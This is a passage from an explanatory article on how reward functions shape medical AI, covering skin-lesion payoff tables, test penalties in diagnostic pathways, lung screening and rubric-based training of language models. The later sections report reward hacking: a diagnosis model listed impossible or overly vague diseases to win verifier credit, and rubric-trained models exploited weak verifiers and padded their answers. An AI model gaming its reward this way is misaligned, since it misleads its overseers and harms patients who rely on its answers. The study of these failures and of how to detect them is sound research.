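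Suppose that one image in 11 shows a cancer. The system gains or loses 1 point on each cancer image and 0.1 on each harmless one, and the discount factor is 0.9. These payoffs alone put the threshold for calling an image a cancer at 9.1%. But if the system would have answered all the later images correctly, it also loses about 1.6 points of future reward when it misses a cancer. This lowers the threshold to about 5.2% without any change to the table.

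Lin and colleagues' rewards also depend on how rare a class is, which is a poor guide to harm. The skin test set contained 44 dermatofibromas, which are benign, and 171 melanomas. A rule based only on rarity would penalise a mistake about a dermatofibroma more heavily than a missed melanoma.

If the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, a second network that learns from the actual rewards can still help by partly correcting for the errors. Barata and colleagues had trained their classifier to give extra weight to rare diagnoses, which distorts its probabilities. If the weighting treats melanomas and moles as equally common, the classifier would give each a 50% chance for an image that looks equally typical of both. In the test set, however, moles outnumbered melanomas by more than five to one, so the real chance of melanoma for such an image would be about 16%.

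But a developer could also correct the probabilities and then apply the table. This would avoid having to retrain the model whenever the values change, a limitation of reward-trained models that Barata and colleagues acknowledge.

Even the test on patients with many moles did not clearly require planning. If a patient's total is the sum of the rewards for each lesion, removing one mole doesn't change the value of removing the next. Reinforcement learning would be more useful if the fourth removal lost more points than the first, or if the system could monitor a mole, see a new image three months later and decide again.

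### Expected rewards shown as probabilities

Barata and colleagues concluded that the payoff table made the AI less overconfident, and suggested that this was one reason the dermatologists did better. The evidence for this depends on what the displayed probabilities meant.

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100%, but Q-values are expected rewards, so they can be negative and can add up to anything. The dermatologists saw percentages from both models, so somebody must have converted the Q-values, but the article does not state how.

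A common method, softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides each result by the total. Lin and colleagues add a softmax layer to their trained Q-network and treat the result as a classifier. If Barata and colleagues did the same, the apparent confidence would depend on the size of the numbers in the table.

Suppose the expected rewards for three diagnoses are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The table below shows the percentages softmax gives for these rewards, and for the same rewards after dividing or multiplying the whole payoff table by ten.

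| Diagnosis | Expected reward | Original table | Table divided by 10 | Table multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1 | 55% | 36% | 99.3% |
| Mole | 0.5 | 33% | 34% | 0.7% |
| Benign keratosis | −0.5 | 12% | 31% | Under 0.01% |

The advice is "melanoma" every time, because rescaling a table never changes which option is best. But a dermatologist would see near-certainty at one scale and an almost even split at another. If doctors wrote their penalties in tens instead of units, the tool's advice would look far more certain with no new information about the patient.

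Even at a sensible scale, the percentages would not be chances of disease. A table might give 1 point for a correct diagnosis, −1 for calling a mole a melanoma and −10 for calling a melanoma a mole. A lesion with a 5% chance of melanoma would then have an expected reward of −0.9 for "melanoma" and 0.45 for "mole". Softmax would turn these rewards into 21% and 79%.

A dermatologist who removes lesions above a 10% chance of melanoma would leave this one alone if the screen showed 5%, but would remove it if the screen showed 21%. Under the table, "mole" is the better answer, because 5% is below the table's threshold of 15.4%. The dermatologist would be adding their own caution to the 21%, which already includes the table's.

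The study measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy. It is 0 bits when a model puts 100% on one diagnosis and about 2.8 bits when it spreads its probabilities evenly over seven. These are the medians:

| | Ordinary model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.30 bits | 1.46 bits |
| Images the model got wrong | 1.13 bits | 1.81 bits |

An entropy of 0.30 bits is roughly a 95% to 5% split between two diagnoses, while 1.46 bits is close to an even split among three. The reward-trained model was therefore much less certain in general. It was less overconfident only if its stated confidence came closer to how often it was right, which entropy doesn't measure. For example, a model that is right 78% of the time but always gives a nearly even split among three diagnoses is underconfident.

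Uncertainty may even have become a weaker sign of error. The ordinary model's median entropy was nearly four times as high on its errors as on all images, whereas the reward-trained model's was only about a quarter higher. A doctor who looked again whenever the percentages were spread out would have rechecked a great many images that the reward-trained model got right.

The reward-trained model was more certain than the ordinary one about the melanomas it correctly identified. Large penalties for missing melanoma could explain this, because softmax turns larger gaps between expected rewards into higher confidence, and those gaps are wider when melanoma is likely than when the choice is between two harmless lesions. The displayed confidence would then partly reflect how much is at stake.

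The dermatologists' better results still stand, but the reason for them is unclear. They may have thought harder when the percentages were spread out, or they may have called more lesions melanoma because melanoma appeared at the top more often. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some dermatologists accurate probabilities next to the table's recommendation, and others the converted Q-values. Researchers could also count how many of the lesions displayed at, say, 70% melanoma were melanomas.

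### Patients' values and later systems

Barata and colleagues list the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation of their study. The University of Queensland's announcement, *Training AI for better skin cancer diagnosis* (2023), was less careful, reporting that co-author Peter Soyer described the tables as embedding the preferences of both patients and clinicians. In the same announcement, co-author Cliff Rosendahl said that doctors and patients should create such tables together, which the study also recommends for the future.

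Researchers working on other medical decisions have since proposed ways to include patients. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* combines a score based on the community's views with one based on physicians' views, using a weight that the system learns. In simulations, the system gave physicians' views more weight when the community's feedback was noisier, and the community's views more weight when physicians' feedback was more biased. A single weight for everyone still can't represent a patient who disagrees with both groups.

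*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) weights a treatment's effectiveness against its toxicity separately for each patient, using a questionnaire the patient answers at each stage of treatment. The two weights add up to 1. A preference score of 0 weights effectiveness and toxicity equally, and a score of 1 gives effectiveness about 84% of the weight. For skin lesions, a similar questionnaire could ask how a patient feels about scars and about the risk of a missed cancer.

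Later skin cancer systems have mostly used other methods. *gPSRM* (2024), which cites the 2023 study, derives its rewards from data. It reports that its changes to training raised accuracy from 88.2% to 91.4% with one learning method and from 87.9% to 92.8% with another. Because accuracy counts all errors equally, these figures can't show whether the system makes the trade-offs that doctors or patients would want.

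*A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis* gives 1 point for any correct class, subtracts 1 for any wrong one and subtracts 0.01 for each move across the image, so it penalises all wrong diagnoses equally. *Skin-R1* (2025), a model that explains its diagnoses in words, has a separate reward for telling malignant lesions from benign ones. This is closer to what the dermatologists wanted in 2023, but it is coarser than 49 separate values.

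Better image recognition has also helped doctors. Yan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2023 study, trained a model on more than 2 million skin images, and it improved clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer by 11%. A stronger classifier leaves fewer doubtful cases in which a payoff table can change the advice. In those that remain, someone still has to decide how many harmless moles are worth removing to catch one more melanoma.

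## Rewards for tools that choose the next test

The skin cancer tool chose a diagnosis from a single image. Other tools start with a few symptoms or results and decide after each new one whether to ask for more or to stop and name a disease. This sequence of questions and tests is a diagnostic pathway. Developers usually score it by giving points for the final diagnosis and subtracting points for every question or test. Some also add points for useful findings.

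### How the charge decides when to stop

A test is worth ordering only if it is expected to raise the final payoff by more than its charge, as with the questions in Murphy and Saenz's experiment. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a test that raises the chance of being right from 80% to 90% adds 0.2 points on average, so it is worth ordering at a charge of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

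A right diagnosis earns a reward 2 points higher than a wrong one, so the largest number of tests worth doing for one extra correct diagnosis is 2 divided by the penalty per test. With a penalty of 0.1, the limit is 20 tests.

*Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis* (Muyama, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used these payoffs for a tool that identifies types of anaemia. The tool could look up 11 items, such as haemoglobin, vitamin B12 and the patient's sex, with a penalty of 1/22 (about 0.045) for each. An extra correct diagnosis therefore justified at most 44 lookups.

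The researchers tested the tool on 114 patients from a Paris hospital and compared it with an ordinary decision tree trained on the same hospital's records. The last two columns below apply the reward formula to their results, counting the final step as the diagnosis and every other step as a new test.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average steps | Score at a charge of 1/22 | Score at a charge of 1/220 |
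|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway tool | 77.2% | 3.2 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | 81.9% | 10.7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The pathway tool scores higher than the tree at the per-test penalty it was trained with, but lower at a tenth of that penalty. The tree needs about 160 more tests for each extra correct diagnosis, so whether it is the better tool depends on how many tests an extra correct diagnosis is worth. The comparison doesn't show how much the penalty reduced accuracy, because the two methods also learn differently. The pathway tool did better than the tree on a measure that gives rare and common types of anaemia equal weight.

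A penalty of this size can also rule out tests for unlikely diseases. If a disease has a 2% chance, even a perfect test for it can raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by only 2 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the expected reward. That is less than the penalty of 1/22, so the tool should not order the test, even if the disease is fatal. If missing that disease lost 10 points instead of 1, the same test would add 0.22.

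### Cheap tests, invasive tests and lupus

In their earlier study, Muyama and colleagues gave each of the 24 items in the lupus version its own penalty. They rated every item from 0 to 5 for invasiveness, waiting time and price, with 5 for the easiest, and combined the ratings into a weight. Fever has a weight of 15 and a kidney biopsy a weight of 1. The penalty is 1 ÷ (λ × weight), where λ is a setting that scales all the penalties together. At λ = 9, which they used in their main comparison, the system loses 0.007 points for checking for fever and 0.11 for a biopsy. One extra correct diagnosis then offsets the penalties for 270 fever checks or 18 biopsies.

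Raising λ lowered the penalty for every test, so pathways grew longer and accuracy rose. Even with λ fixed at 9, the researchers had to choose which saved version of a model to keep. With one learning method, the most accurate versions averaged 98.4% accuracy in 14.4 steps, while versions chosen for a mix of high accuracy and few tests averaged 96.4% in 9.6 steps. Another method reached 98.8% but averaged 22 steps, so it collected nearly all 24 items for a typical patient.

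The researchers examined the errors of one model they had chosen for the mixture. It missed 130 cases of lupus, mainly because it stopped before checking items that would have confirmed the disease. It also diagnosed lupus too early in other patients, sometimes after only two positive antibody tests. Its accuracy of 96.6% implies about 480 errors among the 14,000 synthetic test patients, so around 350 errors were false diagnoses of lupus. The reward scored a false diagnosis the same as a missed case.

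The paper calls its weights "penalty weights", although a high weight means a low penalty. The name is easy to misread, and the published formulas seem to contain that mistake. The score for light testing starts at 100% and subtracts each item's share of the total weight. As printed, it subtracts 5.3 points for checking a patient for fever and 0.4 for a kidney biopsy. If the software follows the printed formula, the training reward discouraged biopsies, while the score used to choose between models penalised them less than fever checks.

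The study also penalised extra steps outside the reward formula, through a discount factor of 0.99. Each extra step took about 0.01 points off the value of an almost certain correct diagnosis, which is more than the explicit penalty for checking fever. The anaemia version in the same study had no penalty per test, and discounting may be one reason why its best models still stopped after about five steps.

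### Bonuses for useful answers

Systems that question patients about symptoms often get points for finding symptoms as well as for the diagnosis. Yuan and Yu (2021), in *Efficient Symptom Inquiring and Diagnosis*, subtract points for every question and add some back when the patient has the symptom asked about. On its own, this bonus favours questions likely to get a "yes", although a "no" can be just as useful for ruling out a disease.

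Yuan and Yu therefore added a second bonus for reducing uncertainty. They measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, as Barata and colleagues did for skin lesions, and reward each drop as a share of the starting entropy. They don't penalise the system when entropy rises, reasoning that it should only fall as information accumulates. This is true only on average, because a surprising answer can increase uncertainty about a case that looked settled.

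Suppose two diseases are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. One answer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits and earns the tool a bonus of 0.53. A second answer makes the diseases equally likely again but loses the tool no points. A third restores the 90% to 10% split and earns another 0.53. The last two answers have doubled the bonus without making the diagnosis more certain. Subtracting points for rises in entropy would remove this flaw, which also made the simulated bicycle go round in circles. The penalty for each question limits the damage, and Yuan and Yu found that changing the weights of the bonuses did not significantly change accuracy.

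Their system stops when entropy falls below a threshold for the leading disease, rather than relying on the charge. During training, it adjusts that threshold whenever it diagnoses the disease correctly. The thresholds reflect how certain the system can usually become about each disease, not how dangerous a mistake would be.

### Computing the whole range of trade-offs

Developers can show a hospital what each amount of testing would achieve, instead of settling on one charge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues compute the set of policies that can't be made more accurate without costing more, or cheaper without losing accuracy. A hospital can then choose one that fits its budget. On tasks that included diagnosing acute kidney injury and predicting deaths from sepsis, their method matched the best existing accuracy with up to 85% lower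 testing costs.

This makes the price of a test a visible choice, but the measure of accuracy also contains a value judgement. Yu and colleagues use the F1 score, which suits rare conditions because a tool can't score well by calling everyone healthy. The score is 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives), so a missed case and a false alarm add the same amount to the denominator. A hospital that considers a missed kidney injury ten times worse than a false alarm would need a different range of policies.

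### A formula for lung screening

Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for individualized lung cancer screening schedules*, trained a tool for people whose CT scans show nodules, small growths in the lung that are occasionally cancer. At each of up to three decisions, the tool recommends an immediate diagnostic work-up, another scan in three months, another scan in a year, or an end to screening. Each case starts with 100 points and loses:

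- 70 for working up a patient without cancer
- 60 for ending the screening of a patient with cancer
- 5 for a delayed diagnosis
- 10 for each test

If the only options are to work up the patient now or end screening now, the formula reduces to four cells:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Work up | 100 | 30 |
| End screening | 40 | 100 |

Finding a cancer gains 60 points and a needless work-up loses 70, so the decision threshold is 70/130, or 54%. Under these payoffs, finding one cancer justifies less than one needless work-up. The patients and professionals in Boone's study of bowel screening accepted more than a thousand false alarms per cancer. The harms of the two procedures differ, but it is hard to believe that they differ by that much.

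Wang and colleagues say that they consulted experts and then tuned the weights so that scores would run from 10 to 100. They give no clinical reason for making a needless work-up worse than a missed cancer. The target range doesn't justify this either, because rescaling the whole formula changes the range but not the advice. The range does help clarify what counts as a test. The lowest score of 10 occurs when a healthy patient has two follow-up scans and then a work-up (100 − 20 − 70), so the 10-point penalty must apply to scans and not to the work-up.

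Adding a follow-up scan as an option replaces the single threshold with two, as in Pauker and Kassirer's analysis. A scan that showed for certain whether a nodule was cancer, and caused no delay, would score 90 for every patient who had it. It would be better than ending screening if the chance of cancer were above 17%, and better than an immediate work-up if the chance were below 86%. Real scans are less informative, so they are worthwhile over a narrower range.

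Taken literally, these numbers would end screening for most people with nodules. Only about 3% of the 10,417 people from whom the researchers drew their sample were cancer cases in the study. But the tool did not learn from a typical group. The researchers used all 308 cancer cases and an equal number of people without cancer, or about one in 33 of those available. A kind of nodule that is cancerous half the time in this sample would be cancerous only about 3% of the time in the full group. A policy learned from the sample therefore acts at much lower real risks than the formula suggests:

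| Decision | Threshold in the formula | Equivalent in the full group |
|---|---|---|
| Work up rather than end screening, if no scan is available | 54% | 3.4% |
| Perfect scan rather than end screening | 17% | 0.6% |
| Work up rather than perfect scan | 86% | 15% |

The right-hand column looks far more like cautious medicine. The sampling method seems to have offset the odd weights, intentionally or not, so a developer who corrected the probabilities without revising the formula could make the tool order dangerously few tests.

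The formula deducts 5 points for a delayed diagnosis, however long the delay. It counts a diagnosis as delayed only if the tool's schedule takes longer than doctors took in the original screening trial. A cancer found late, on one yearly scan, scores 85, while one found on time, on the second of two three-monthly scans, scores only 80 because it took an extra scan.

The best overall model had error rates of 12.3% for needless work-ups, 9.7% for missed cancers and 11.7% for delays. Each rate is a percentage of all 154 patients in the validation group, half of whom had cancer. The model missed 15 of the 77 cancers (19%) and sent 19 of the 77 people without cancer for a needless work-up (25%). A hospital needs these larger percentages to estimate error rates in its own clinic, where the share of patients with cancer is different.

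### Language models that list possible diagnoses

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to diagnose pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, ranks up to ten possible diseases and requests tests to tell them apart. A simulator supplies the results, and the model then gives a final diagnosis. During training, a larger language model, the verifier, checks whether the correct disease is on the list and where it ranks.

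If the correct disease is in position i, the model earns:

points = e^(−i/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j on the list

The setting τ controls how steeply the points fall from one position to the next. At τ = 0.8, a list of two diseases earns 0.78 points if the first is correct and 0.22 if the second is. A list of three earns 0.73, 0.21 or 0.06. The model also gets 0.1 points for requesting tests that can distinguish the diseases it listed.

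Hua and colleagues wanted short lists with the most likely disease at the top. They prove that a shorter list gets a higher reward than a longer one if both contain the correct disease in the same position. But the model has to produce its list without a way to confirm that the correct disease is on it.

Under that uncertainty, the ranking formula favours naming a single disease. The points for all the positions on a list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the listed diseases' probabilities. That average can't exceed the highest probability, which is the expected reward for listing only the likeliest disease.

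Suppose a growth has an 85% chance of being benign and a 15% chance of being cancer. Naming only the benign condition earns 0.85 points on average. Listing the cancer second earns 0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.22, or about 0.70, and the extra 0.1 for useful tests raises that to only about 0.80. A doctor would want to see the cancer on the list, but the formula doesn't include severity, so the scores would be the same if the second disease were a harmless cyst.

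The trained model did not go that far. The researchers compared several versions of the reward:

| Reward for the list | Correct disease on first list | Correct final diagnosis | Average length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a correct disease anywhere | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8 at first, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

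When a correct disease anywhere in the list earned a point, extra guesses could only help, and the lists grew almost to the limit of ten. The ranking formula shortened them, but they still contained far more than one disease. The model was instructed to give several possibilities, and adding diseases near the bottom of a list reduces its reward very little. At τ = 0.8, going from five diseases to ten lowers the reward for a correct first choice by less than 0.002. Harder training could still move the model towards single answers.

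### Two ways of gaming the verifier

Hua and colleagues report two kinds of reward hacking. The model added rare diseases to every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex, because a few training cases had rare diagnoses. It also named categories so broad that the verifier accepted them as matches for many diseases.

They responded with a penalty of 0.3 points, and a list that triggers it also loses its points for a correct diagnosis. The verifier applies the penalty if any listed disease doesn't exist or clearly contradicts the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer. To catch vague answers, it also compares each entry with the diseases the original pathologists considered. An entry that matches most of them is too broad to be useful. "Malignant tumour", for example, might match the correct cancer and four others the pathologists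 had ruled out.

This second check needs a record of the alternatives, and only 384 of the 959 training cases had one. Vague answers remained in at least one published example, a 96-year-old woman with Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels, on her eyelid. The trained model listed ten possibilities. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic epithelial tumor", and none of the ten was Kaposi sarcoma. The instructions for the final evaluation allowed a "close approximation" and left out the comparison with the pathologists' alternatives, so some vague answers may have counted as correct there too. A human expert who checked 50 cases found the correct disease on 68% of the model's first lists, close to the automatic figure of 64.8%, which suggests that vague answers did not inflate the results much.

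### Credit for severe diseases

Doctors often investigate a dangerous disease even when a harmless one is more likely. In *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) built this habit into the reward for a system that questions patients and lists possible diseases. The training data include a correct list for each patient, which may contain several diseases because symptoms alone often can't identify a single one.

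The system gains credit during questioning when it correctly rules out another severe disease, and loses credit if it later puts that disease back on its list. At the end, it gets more credit for the share of severe diseases on the correct list that its own list includes. If the correct list has two severe diseases and the system names one, it gets half of this credit.

The two kinds of credit limit each other. A system could earn all of the final credit by listing every severe disease it knows, but it would lose the credit for ruling them out. The credit for ruling diseases out resembles the safe extra points of the shaping theorem, but the system keeps it when the case ends, so it changes what the system optimises, as Fansi Tchango and colleagues intended. Their reward still counts all severe diseases equally, so the system loses as much for missing one that kills over years as for missing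 one that kills within hours.

### Credit for evidence and for handing over a case

A model can also guess correctly without doing the tests that would justify its answer. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, tried to prevent this in a system that interviews simulated patients with rare diseases, orders tests and consults specialists. A correct diagnosis earns:

points = 0.10 + 0.90 × √(share of the available imaging reports obtained)

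A correct guess earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1 with all of them. Ordering a scan doesn't count until a specialist has reported on it, and asking for the same report twice adds nothing.

This reward does not penalise each test, although it limits the number of turns per case, so its bias is the opposite of the lupus tool's. A system that has already reached a confident diagnosis after three of four reports can raise its score from 0.88 to 1 by obtaining the fourth, even if that report could not change anything.

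After reinforcement learning, the model investigated more and was more accurate. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%, and the turns spent on examinations, tests and searches rose from 10.2 to 17.8 per case. The number of actions that revealed anything new about the patient rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Some of the extra turns were literature searches, which can help without revealing anything about the patient, but a real hospital would still want to know how many of the others were unnecessary.

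The system can also defer, handing the case to a human doctor. Zhan and colleagues reward deferring on cases that other models had repeatedly failed to solve, with 0.15 points early in training and 0.45 later. Deferring on any other case loses 0.05 points. A wrong diagnosis after some work-up scores 0, so on those other cases it scores higher than deferring.

Suppose the system has all the imaging reports and estimates a 50% chance that the case belongs to the unsolved group. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20 points. A diagnosis with a 25% chance of being right is worth 0.25 points, so the system should give it even though it is probably wrong. If a wrong diagnosis lost 0.5 points, the same diagnosis would be worth −0.125 points and the system should defer.

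## Physicians' scoring rubrics as rewards for language models

When a language model answers a worried parent in several paragraphs, there is no single diagnosis to compare with a record. Developers often score such answers with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each add or deduct a set number of points. A rubric is a payoff table for free text, in which the points depend on what the answer contains, such as a warning or a false claim, and not on what happens to the patient.

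### Points for what an answer contains

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Health-SCORE* as more than 5,000 conversations with over 48,000 physician-written criteria, developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of all the positive points available.

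Suppose the parent of a two-month-old baby with a fever asks for advice, and the rubric has three criteria (invented here):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | +10 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +4 |
| Suggests aspirin | −6 |

An answer that advises taking the baby to a doctor but also suggests aspirin scores (10 − 6) ÷ 14 = 29%, the same as an answer that only explains how to take a temperature (4 ÷ 14).

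Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the formula for training that never falls below zero:

reward = (points for desirable criteria met + points for undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total points, ignoring minus signs

Both answers now score 10 ÷ 20 = 50%, and even a blank page scores 30% because it does not suggest aspirin. For any one question, the two formulas rank answers in the same order. The usual training method only needs to compare answers to the same question. The model writes several, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

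### From grading to training

HealthBench began as a test, but a score that a computer can calculate can also be used as a reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria from reference answers for each of about 20,000 medical questions. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, pitfalls to avoid 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3, so four optional criteria outweigh an essential one.

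The model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a single mark out of ten. The best version used one overall mark from a judge that saw the whole rubric, instead of a sum of points.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared physician-written and machine-written rubrics on about 3,500 HealthBench questions. Training with the physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Machine-written rubrics gave 35.9% when they were generated with a reference answer and 32.0% without one. Much of the useful medical judgement seems to have come from the reference answers, so doctors may not need to write every criterion.

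In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), doctors corrected machine drafts instead. For each of 7,034 medical questions from real users, three physicians chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to fit the majority's choice, and physicians revised them until two agreed. The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours, or just over five minutes per question, and cost about $15,000. The drafting instructions called for criteria in positive form and had no field for points, so the doctors mostly decided what a good answer should include and had little say in how much each item was worth.

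Their corrections still helped on HealthBench, where a small model's score rose from 40.6% to 46.9% after training with the drafts and to 51.0% with the corrected versions. On a separate test of safety and ethics, however, the model trained with the drafts scored higher, at 85.3% against 81.7%.

Yang and colleagues cut costs further by condensing HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones, each worth +1 or −1. A model that invents a laboratory result therefore loses one point, the same as for any other fault on the list.

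### Credit that stronger judges rejected

Rubric training relies on a verifier to check each criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions with machine-written rubrics, then repeated the training, changing only the verifier.

The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers for comparison but was not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92%.

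Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If a model gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

The rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak verifier and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. The rate on medical questions rose similarly in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak verifier.

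The 65% applies only to new credit, so it does not mean that the panel rejected most of the model's points. Part of the rise could also come from the verifier's random errors, which make up more of the new credit as real improvement slows, even if the model is no better at exploiting them.

HealthBench scores are separate evidence of harm. In training with the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% even though the verifier's own scores kept rising. With the strong verifier, the model's score reached about 32% and stayed there.

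Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three patterns. The medical examples here are invented:

- **Partial answers (36%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some. An answer that says to stop taking ibuprofen gets credit for "says to stop ibuprofen and explains why".
- **Unstated content (35%).** The verifier fills in something the answer never says. Advice to "watch for changes" gets credit for "lists the signs of dehydration".
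- **Loose matches (29%).** The answer is on the right topic but makes a different claim. A general remark about kidney function gets credit for "says to halve the dose in kidney disease".

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, loose matching also let a model earn credit for overly broad diagnoses. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

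A developer without a panel can look for a warning sign in the model. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's scores gave no reason to stop training.

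In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known flaw to the reward instead of looking for natural ones. They trained a small model on HealthBench questions and gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer that contained self-praise. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8% to 36.1%, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4%. A bonus for a particular format had no such effect on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the model rarely produced that format, so training had little chance to reinforce it. A flaw in a verifier can therefore go unnoticed in one training run but affect the results of a longer one.

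### An error in applying the rubric, or a gap in the rubric

In every error listed above, the criterion was sound, but the verifier gave credit for something the answer didn't contain. A rubric can also lack a criterion it needs. If an answer correctly says the feverish baby should see a doctor but adds a false claim about vaccines, it loses no points under the three-criterion rubric, however carefully a judge applies it.

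Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps by having the panel compare the original model with the one trained under the strong verifier. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings they gave without it, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
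|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, with more factual claims and more false ones. Credit for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose from 26% to 60%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a similar loss in whatever an objective leaves out. The evidence is a correlation, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more penalties to see whether the problem went away.

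The judges without a rubric also applied values that somebody had written by hand. Their instructions were to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with that, but it directly disadvantages long answers.

The reversal was weaker when the researchers tested the same trained model on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on avoiding faults, which may be why its rubric scores agreed more often with the ratings of judges who had no rubric. The questions were also different, so the penalties may not fully explain the weaker reversal.

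### Whether the points should add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it mainly to adding up the points, because an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost points by meeting easier ones.

The study used two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the usual score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, and the researchers kept these out of training. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters several times and changed the reward each time:

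| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled and formatting worth 0 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

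When the reward was the ordinary sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, so a doctor who tried to fix the problem by raising the most important numbers would probably have failed. Shorter answers barely helped either.

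Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, also rewrites a long checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it does everything in the group, and loses them if it commits a failure listed for that group, such as delaying urgent care.

In the fever example, one group might combine "see a doctor today" with "does not suggest aspirin" for 16 points, leaving 4 for the thermometer advice. An answer that recommends a doctor and aspirin then scores 0%, while one with only the thermometer advice scores 20%. A doctor might well prefer the first answer, since it gets the baby to someone who can correct the mistake. Grouping stops easy points from making up for a serious omission, but it also removes credit for the most important advice when the answer fails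 another item in the group.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how each reward changed. Under the ordinary sum, naming an extra item without discussing it gained 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lost only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the gain and the loss were both 2.2 points. A developer could run this test before training the model.

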